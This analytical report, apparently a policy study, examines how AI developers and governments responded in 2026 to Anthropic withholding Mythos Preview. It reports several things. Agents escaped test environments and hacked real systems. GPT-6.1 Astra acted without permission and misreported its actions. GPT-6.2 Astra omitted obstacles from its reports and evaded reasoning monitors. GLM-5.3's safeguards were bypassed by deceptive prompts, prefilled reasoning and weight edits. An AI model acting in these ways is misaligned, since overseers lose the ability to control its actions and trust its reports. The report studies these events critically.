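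Anthropic's announcement gave Chinese companies something to measure themselves against. In June the security firm 360 claimed that its flaw-finding system, Tulongfeng, had matched Mythos, and its founder called it the Chinese version of Mythos, according to Exame. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 by name. Both companies may have started their work for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Z.ai says that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 but trained it longer on more varied tasks, and that the model's cyber skills improved faster than expected. Anthropic had given much the same account of how Mythos Preview gained its skills.

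Z.ai also adopted some of the caution, opening hosted access to GLM-5.3 on 14 August but holding the weights back for about two weeks. According to traeai, the company promised "a staged approach to release", in which selected security partners would test the model first. Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme, a name OpenAI had been using since February. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights.

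The borrowed name and the early access for security partners suggest that Z.ai was copying American companies. But it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, as Zhipu AI, so it had promised to manage severe risks long before Mythos. The delay also suited Z.ai commercially, because customers who wanted GLM-5.3 in those two weeks had to use its own service. Moonshot, a Chinese rival, had held back the weights of Kimi K3 for 11 days in July, and Commey records no safety reason for that gap. Z.ai's delay was similar in length, but its explanation was new.

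Z.ai rejected the principle behind Anthropic's restriction. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools, and that a few closed providers should not control them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary delay with the continuing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, Z.ai's public explanation is some evidence of a norm that developers should test a dangerous model before publishing it, though Z.ai gave no sign of accepting that they should keep it private.

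Two weeks was too short for repairs, and most of the flaws Z.ai had found were still under embargo at the launch. With the values used above in Commey's formula, lengthening a four-month window by two weeks raises the chance of a head start from 42 to 45 percent.

The added safeguards were also weak. Anthropic's researchers bypassed them 64 percent of the time with a deceptive prompt and 92 percent of the time by writing the start of the model's reasoning for it, according to Tom's Hardware. They also edited the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse, and GLM-5.3 then refused only 6 percent of harmful requests. Verifying users could protect only the version on Z.ai's servers. If Z.ai would otherwise have published immediately, the example of Anthropic and OpenAI delayed an effectively unrestricted release by two weeks but did not make it less likely.

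## August to December 2026: how other developers responded

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI, Meta and Google each delayed or restricted a model, as Anthropic had done with Claude Mythos Preview in April. The order of events alone does not show that they were copying Anthropic. The case for a precedent effect is stronger if the developer had not already planned the step, it cites the earlier example, and nothing else would explain the decision. The last condition is hard to meet here because each company had its own reason for caution. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from several companies, including all four named here, escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems.

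### OpenAI and the two Astra models

In early September, OpenAI rated its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It released Astra anyway, in a version that refused advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

OpenAI had little need for Anthropic's example in this, because its framework already required strong safeguards for Critical models and its restricted cyber access programme predated the Mythos announcement. Unlike Anthropic, it also did not completely withhold its model from the public.

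GPT-6.1 Astra is a better candidate for a precedent effect, because OpenAI changed its plans. It had meant to release the model in October but dropped the launch, according to a 28 September *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it was doing. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its own actions. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI struggled to get that persistence without the unauthorised behaviour.

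Anthropic had feared what people would do with Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI was worried about what GPT-6.1 did unasked. OpenAI could therefore have learned from Anthropic's example only that a company can hold back a finished product. OpenAI also faced more immediate pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was to hold a hearing on rogue agents that week. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, as news of OpenAI's decision broke, so OpenAI was not matching a rival's restraint that day either.

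Sixteen days earlier, Sam Altman had publicly agreed with Dario Amodei that developers should slow down. After that, it would have been embarrassing to launch a model that had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. So Amodei may have influenced the decision indirectly, but the failed tests are enough to explain it.

OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes the company's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI again rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and the new version was the first model it had released at its High level for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on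 its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

Leaving out obstacles is similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The new model may have had the fault less severely, since GPT-6.1 had done worse than earlier models on key safety measures. Customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra. Other developers could see that a company may cancel a launch over such faults and then launch the next model before removing them all.

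### Meta's delay and Google's change of plan

On 15 September, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that Meta had held back a model in its Muse series. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown, which Amodei had called for three days earlier. Zuckerberg therefore does not seem to have been presenting Meta as a follower. Meta may still have learned from Mythos that announcing a delay can win a company credit, but the reason it gave was its own safety and security concerns.

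Google changed course more visibly. In April, Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said customers should not expect a separate cyber version of its Gemini models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*, he thought companies should combine a strong general model with suitable tools and access controls. But on 21 July Google announced a cyber version, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and limited it to governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind (2026) attributed the limit to the technology's "dual-use nature" and said early access would give defenders a head start.

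On 2 September Google set up a permanent channel for such access, open to selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* calls it the Fairwind Program, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as high-priority defenders. On 30 September Google announced a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, but withheld it from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Fairwind members got it first, without its cyber guardrails.

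Google said that a model this capable needed a phased release and that it would use the first group's feedback to improve its safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* adds that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Google may also have had a commercial reason to announce Argon before it was ready to sell the model. It had not released a new flagship since November 2025, and a limited release let it publish test scores that compared well with those of GPT-6 Astra.

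Google's reversal between April and July suggests that it learned from its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI had both restricted cyber models by then, and Google gave much the same argument for doing so. But deSouza had only ruled out a separate version and had not ruled out restricting access. Google may also have changed its mind because its own models had become good enough at finding flaws to make a cyber version worth offering.

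Google restricted Argon for less than seven weeks. *What is Google Gemini 4 Neon Launch?* (Jagran Josh, 2026) reports that Argon was already in the public Gemini app by 18 November, when Google replaced it there with Gemini 4 Neon. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (The Free Press Journal) reports that only Fairwind defenders would get the cyber version of Neon. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic thus all came to sell a guarded model to the public and offer a less guarded one to chosen defenders.

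| Decision in 2026 | Came after an earlier example? | Already planned? | Stated reason refers to the example? | Other causes that could suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities | Yes | Largely, under its 2025 framework | No | Its own Critical threshold |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Yes | Unclear | No | Its own safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | No; it had planned to launch | No | Failed tests, incidents, legal and political pressure |
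| Google gives Argon to defenders first | Yes | Partly; Fairwind was four weeks old | No | Unfinished safeguards, the government's process |
| OpenAI promises to embed evaluators | Yes, by hours | No public plan | Yes | Incidents explain the wish for oversight, but not this form of it |

### The embedded-evaluator pledge

OpenAI openly copied one of Anthropic's practices in September. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to taking in evaluators, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would come from groups such as METR. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine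 both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that they would have desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees, according to *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026). The summer's incidents may explain why OpenAI wanted more oversight, but they do not explain why it followed Anthropic on this specific measure within hours. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote only that "Dario is right". xAI was also selling data-centre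 capacity to Anthropic.

OpenAI took nine weeks to act on the promise. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that on 16 November OpenAI announced it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research to evaluate its models. By then the White House had also encouraged such arrangements, and on the day of the announcement California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental systems. OpenAI disputes the allegation. The promise is clear evidence of copying, but OpenAI had other reasons to keep it. Bringing in researchers to test models can also involve much less than embedding them in the company. By the end of November, Anthropic had embedded staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

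Anthropic also followed OpenAI. In July Altman said on a podcast that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", and OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reported this six weeks before Amodei used the same phrase in his title. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to disclose that it had paused training over the summer's incidents.

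On 14 September Altman said that developers' older policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, had focused on the release of finished models, but danger could now arise during training. OpenAI had therefore begun to write a *safety case*, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement-learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he hoped other developers would build on the idea. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run. He may have taken the idea from Altman or reached it himself.

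Amodei and Altman disagreed about how much companies could do without government help. Amodei thought some forms of coordination needed the government to exempt companies from antitrust law. Altman replied that nobody needed an exemption to begin earning public confidence, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). OpenAI had evidently worried about antitrust law too, since it had recently asked legislators whether a joint pause would break it.

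### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei had long expected rivals to copy practices such as embedded evaluators. He calls this a race to the top, and in his September essay he describes it as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". In the November sequel, he compares the pressure from recruits, customers and the press to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to organise it. He also names two other ways one company's conduct can reduce risk across the industry. Others can use the safety techniques it publishes, and detailed public accounts of risk help outsiders oversee every developer.

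His most concrete example is recruitment, which can spread a practice only if candidates can see it and if adopting it would hurt a rival less than losing recruits. If so, companies would be more likely to copy a rival's published policies and use of outside evaluators than its decision to withhold a flagship model, which is roughly what happened in the autumn of 2026.

Amodei does not say which practices have spread through recruits, so outsiders cannot check his claim. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that rivals may overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits, because people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it values.

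At least some customers, however, were pushing developers towards weaker safeguards. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports an October post in which Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially. They included holding back Mythos for months and keeping strict biological safeguards, which rivals sometimes use as a selling point against Anthropic.

In the same post, Amodei said the strategy works only for a company at the frontier. In a footnote to the November essay, he wrote that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. The statements are compatible if several companies can be at the frontier at once. But Mowshowitz considers the footnote an important concession. If a close second can also pull others upward, Anthropic has less reason to speed up the whole field by trying to stay first.

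### The delays announced on 30 November

In the November essay, Amodei announced several restrictions, which some reports confused with one another. Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining* for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January. It had separately paused the general release of some models it had already built, because the classifiers meant to catch misuse were not good enough for them. It had also limited its own employees' use of one new model while it improved monitoring. The headline and opening of Johnson's CyberScoop article describe the six-week pretraining delay as a delay to the latest model's release, although the article later quotes Amodei on the release pause separately.

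Withholding a finished model and delaying pretraining have different effects on direct risk and set different precedents. If Anthropic withholds a finished model, nobody outside the company can misuse it in the meantime. Delaying pretraining postpones a more capable model but doesn't protect anyone from existing ones. A rival that copied only the training delay could still release any dangerous model it already had.

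*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training mainly to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei admitted that it would recover some of the lost time.

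He called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI quotes him as saying that Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind them. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety research was exempt. Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a legal limit on how fast AI systems may help build their successors.

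### OpenAI's statement the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which society could raise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They also wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model. In a post on X, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him.

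Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. GPT-2 had set records on this measure in 2019. They called it their closest approximation to a model's IQ and said OpenAI would publish its own progress, although the figures were commercially sensitive. Perplexity does not measure hacking or deception, so, as they accepted, it could only supplement other tests. Companies' figures would be comparable only if they all used the same text.

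The statement is weak evidence of copying, even though it came so soon after the essay. Altman and Brockman did not mention Anthropic or promise to match its delay, and OpenAI may have chosen the date because it was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Their example of restraint was OpenAI's own pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". They complained that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Twelve days earlier, when asked about Anthropic's safety, Altman had said, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing."

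This uncertainty can defeat restraint even when everyone wants it. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two companies have the preferences that Bicchieri ascribes to people who follow a norm. Each values holding back together at 4, releasing together at 2, releasing alone at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then:

- holding back is worth 4*p*
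- releasing is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 − *p*

Holding back is the better choice for a company only if the probability that the other will also hold back, *p*, is above 40 percent. If each company estimates *p* at 30 percent, both will release, even though each would have preferred that both wait. If credible information raised both estimates to 50 percent, both would hold back. Evaluators embedded in the companies could provide that information, but only if they are allowed to share their findings with rivals or the public.

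### Objections to Anthropic's example

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the training delay happened. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, because the company decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. Embedded evaluators could check both, but Amodei did not say that anyone would.

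The post also supplies some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which said the company had recently put off pretraining a new model by more than a month. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to competitors. This is a more convincing signal than an essay, in the sense used in *Decoding Intentions*, because a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus. The disclosure also means that the delay was at least five weeks old when the newspapers reported it as new.

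Critics also doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the November essay, but this is weak evidence that investors rewarded caution, because MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Amodei cannot easily claim both a large sacrifice and a race to the top, because the more investors reward caution, the more reason rivals have to imitate it and the less Anthropic gives up by delaying.

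Others argue that Anthropic's example encourages racing more than care. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, said in a 2025 debate that if a company so worried about AI is building it, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Amodei answers that abstaining would leave the technology to less careful developers and authoritarian states, while taking part lets Anthropic change how others build it. His argument is persuasive only if Anthropic's effect on its rivals' caution outweighs its effect on their speed, and nobody has measured either effect.

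The six-week delay looks small compared with how much Anthropic had sped up. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The delay did not stop all progress, but even if it had, Anthropic working at double speed would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the old pace. At 1.3 times the old pace, it would make about 60 weeks' worth.

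If Anthropic's standard of safety is as inadequate as Mowshowitz thinks, rivals could match it and still be unsafe. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, but Anthropic itself waits 14 days. He can reply that a company that waited three months alone would fall behind. Anthropic had already used the same reasoning in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that setting an example has limited influence, because if rivals reliably followed Anthropic, it could wait the full 90 days and expect them to do the same.

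Finally, some suspect that Anthropic wants rules its competitors cannot afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti replied that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their concern, though they may be sincere and still propose rules that suit them. Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily bear the cost of government tests, resident evaluators and long waits, while a new developer approaching the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small firms but not the challengers most likely to compete with Anthropic. In September Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported a slower pace provided that a handful of organisations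 did not control it.

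## April to December 2026: how governments responded

In April 2026 Anthropic told governments that its newest model, Mythos Preview, could break into important software, and that it was withholding the model for that reason. Most of the first official reactions were to the model's abilities rather than to its restriction. Bank regulators would have had at least as much reason to worry if Anthropic had put the model on sale. Officials copying the restriction, citing it or building a rule on it would be evidence that it set a precedent for governments.

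### First reactions to Mythos

Within days of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell met the heads of major American banks to discuss what the model meant for their security. *After Mythos*, a commentary from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the officials' concern warranted. The meeting imposed no duties. It may have led banks to patch faster, but JPMorganChase was the only bank among Anthropic's launch partners, so most of the others probably had to look for flaws with weaker tools.

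Mythos had a more practical effect on government testing. In March the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to Just Security, several agencies got around the ban to test how Mythos could help with defence. One was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later published assessments of Chinese open-weight models. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported that CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The agreements extended an existing practice, since a February opinion piece, Fox News' *AI raises the stakes for national security*, had already praised the center for testing models before wide release.

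Allied governments mostly failed to get access that spring, though Britain's AI Security Institute succeeded. European officials questioned why a private American company was making decisions so important to their security. An April analysis by the law firm CMS, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, cited a Politico report that it was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had seen the model. The White House reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations to Glasswing, but Anthropic admitted about 150 in June, so the resistance at most delayed the expansion. The same month, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning that did not oblige developers to do anything.

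The best evidence that the episode changed federal policy is an executive order of 2 June. The order asked developers to give the government early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that intelligence agencies would help test the models. After the Mythos announcement, the White House had reportedly begun to consider vetting models. The process was still voluntary in September, when Google took part with Gemini 4 Argon.

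### Which rules the episode influenced

The link to Mythos is weaker for the other measures that governments adopted or began to enforce in 2026.

| Measure | Binding force on developers | Under way before April 2026? | Evidence that a release decision influenced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June | Voluntary | Partly | The White House considered it after Mythos |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Probably | None evident |
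| EU power to fine developers, from 2 August | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes | None; legislators had already set the date |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Voluntary | No | Indirect; Anthropic had already promised to take in evaluators |
| US–China incident hotline, September | None | Unclear | Timing only |

Several American states had begun to regulate the most capable models before Mythos. California's SB 53 has required large developers to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents since 1 January 2026. CMS notes that the law does not forbid anyone to release a dangerous model, and that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In his 10 June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported and dates that support to early 2026. Two California bills on outside checks, SB 813 on independent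 oversight bodies and AB 1405 on AI auditors, date from February 2025, so Mythos did not inspire them, though it may have won them votes.

The European Union has stronger powers. Developers that have signed its code of practice, including Anthropic, must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before they put a powerful general-purpose model on the EU market. They may sell the model only if the risk is acceptable. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules.

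CMS doubted, however, that the EU had clear authority over Mythos Preview. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market and to systems whose output people use in Europe, and Mythos Preview was not on general sale there. Anthropic could probably also have claimed an exemption for research and testing before sale. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Glasswing probably was not such a test. Restricting a model may therefore also put it outside the authority of regulators whose powers depend on a sale.

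There is better evidence that legislators copied one another. In June two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft bill that would make large developers report critical safety incidents and would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who think the draft draws on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those laws had built on developers' own safety frameworks, so policies written in 2023 and 2024 seem to have influenced a federal draft through state law. No one can show a similar influence for a decision to withhold a particular model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) expects California's choices in implementing its law to have consequences around the world.

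The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September, is not legally binding. The companies promised to evaluate their models internally, hire independent auditors and give their boards oversight, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. They also promised to keep their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump had asked them for "tremendous self-policing". By November, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

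Associated Press links the Accord to alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* attributes growing calls in Washington for safety standards to rogue models. A release decision was therefore not the main cause of the Accord, but a developer's example may have influenced its terms. Anthropic had promised to bring in outside evaluators 17 days before the Accord, and Amodei later observed that the Accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The companies may also have proposed these terms themselves.

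Just Security predicted that Mythos would give China more reason to negotiate over AI security, perhaps at a summit planned for May. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By then agents from American companies had broken into real systems, and those break-ins explain the need for a hotline better than Mythos does, since Anthropic had withheld it in April. The hotline lets each government warn the other but does not require either to restrict a model.

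### Mythos as an argument for binding rules

Amodei used Mythos to argue for much stronger laws. In his June essay, he wrote that it "proves beyond doubt" that AI models now have strategic consequences for whole countries. In 2023 and 2024, he had expected early legislation to miss the real dangers because nobody knew what form they would take. Anthropic had therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their tests and safety procedures. He now thought the risks were clear and wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

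Under Anthropic's proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release or reverse it. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer also earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the evaluator in that proposal could not block a release.

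The British tests support what Amodei said about hacking. They are not evidence about biological weapons or loss of control, and he wrote only that those risks "may" follow. His argument also rests on what Mythos Preview could do, which Anthropic could have demonstrated without withholding the model. But the restriction probably made him more believable, because a company that merely wanted to advertise its model could have sold it.

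The power he proposed would not have affected Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already withholding. It would matter for a less careful American developer, but would do little about Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 as a download that Americans could copy whatever their government decided.

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to legislators. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported that the bill would let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds are far below the level at which OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* supports a clear number because it leaves officials less room to punish a company they dislike. But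 officials would have to apply the number to an unreleased model, and honest experts who agreed on the threshold could still disagree about whether the model would cause $100 million or $10 billion in damage.

In November Amodei called for the government to have further powers to stop training and internal use as well as releases, and to block a model whose safeguards had not kept pace with its abilities, even if the model posed no immediate danger. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they complied. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. Others thought the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI.

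### The agency that would decide

Amodei named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) as an agency that could set the thresholds and block models, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece. CAISSI was formerly called CAISI. In September, Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

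CAISSI could not do this job under its present mandate. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary standards among its tasks, but no power to block anything. The evaluations focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of human control, one of the dangers Amodei wants tested, is not on that list. CAISSI must also protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which fits awkwardly with regulating the same companies at home.

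The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and in November it still had no permanent head. The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, which is too sweeping. The center published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and has since issued guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, which NIST lists among its news. But Congress had asked in August why the center's reports on the safety of some AI systems had stopped.

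The center was also losing some of its independence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people thought the move would bring the center influence and money. Others feared that the White House would soften the center's findings to please the industry. The House draft from June would give the center a basis in law and $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, but the guidelines it writes would still be voluntary.

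Such an agency could use the power to block models unfairly. The Cato Institute thinks the way the White House applied its evaluation framework shows that officials will use wide discretion unfairly, and it wants the government to defend any shutdown before a judge. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 supports that demand, because the letter containing it gave no specific reason. Amodei also asks for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

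### Whether voluntary restraint leads to law

Amodei hopes that Anthropic's voluntary steps will become formal rules. Some proposals resemble what developers were already doing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would make testing mandatory. It would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to a model before the public, as Glasswing does. US funding rules for risky flu research followed the scientists' voluntary pause within months, but the government does not fund Anthropic's or OpenAI's models the way it funds that research.

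The opposing argument is that voluntary restraint gives governments an excuse to wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised Anthropic for withholding Mythos Preview but warned legislators not to assume that other developers would follow the precedent. It cited an allegation that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity and then released it without some of the safeguards the rating required. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked what government testers were supposed to do if companies were hiring their own evaluators. Companies can also limit those evaluators' access or dismiss them.

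The Accord is the best evidence for this view. In September leading developers were publicly asking for outside checks, and Trump answered with promises he could not enforce. Yet he would probably have opposed a law anyway. He had rejected calls for regulation, and his administration had favoured light regulation long before Mythos. Voluntary restraint may have made it easier for him to refuse, but it was not the reason he refused.

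Trump has refused to slow AI development, arguing that strict rules would hold back American companies and help China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Z.ai's speed gives this argument some force, since it took only 20 weeks to publish a model that matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion and wants the United States to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would preserve the American lead and give American companies time to be careful. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", which is much harder to defend because his own officials took Fable 5 seriously enough to restrict it. His administration has opposed general rules while intervening in particular cases, so developers can learn little from one case about how it will treat the next.

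Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk. Anthropic had itself abandoned one in February, when it withdrew its pledge to pause. It may become clearer in 2027 whether the Accord prepares the way for a law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

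### Whether the cyber approach suits other dangers

Just Security calls the approach of Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber "uniquely effective" for cybersecurity, because when a model can find software flaws, defenders can use it to fix them almost as easily as attackers can use it to break in. It says other dangers may need other methods, though it doesn't say which. Biology is an obvious candidate, because nobody can protect people against a new virus the way a software company can patch millions of machines overnight.

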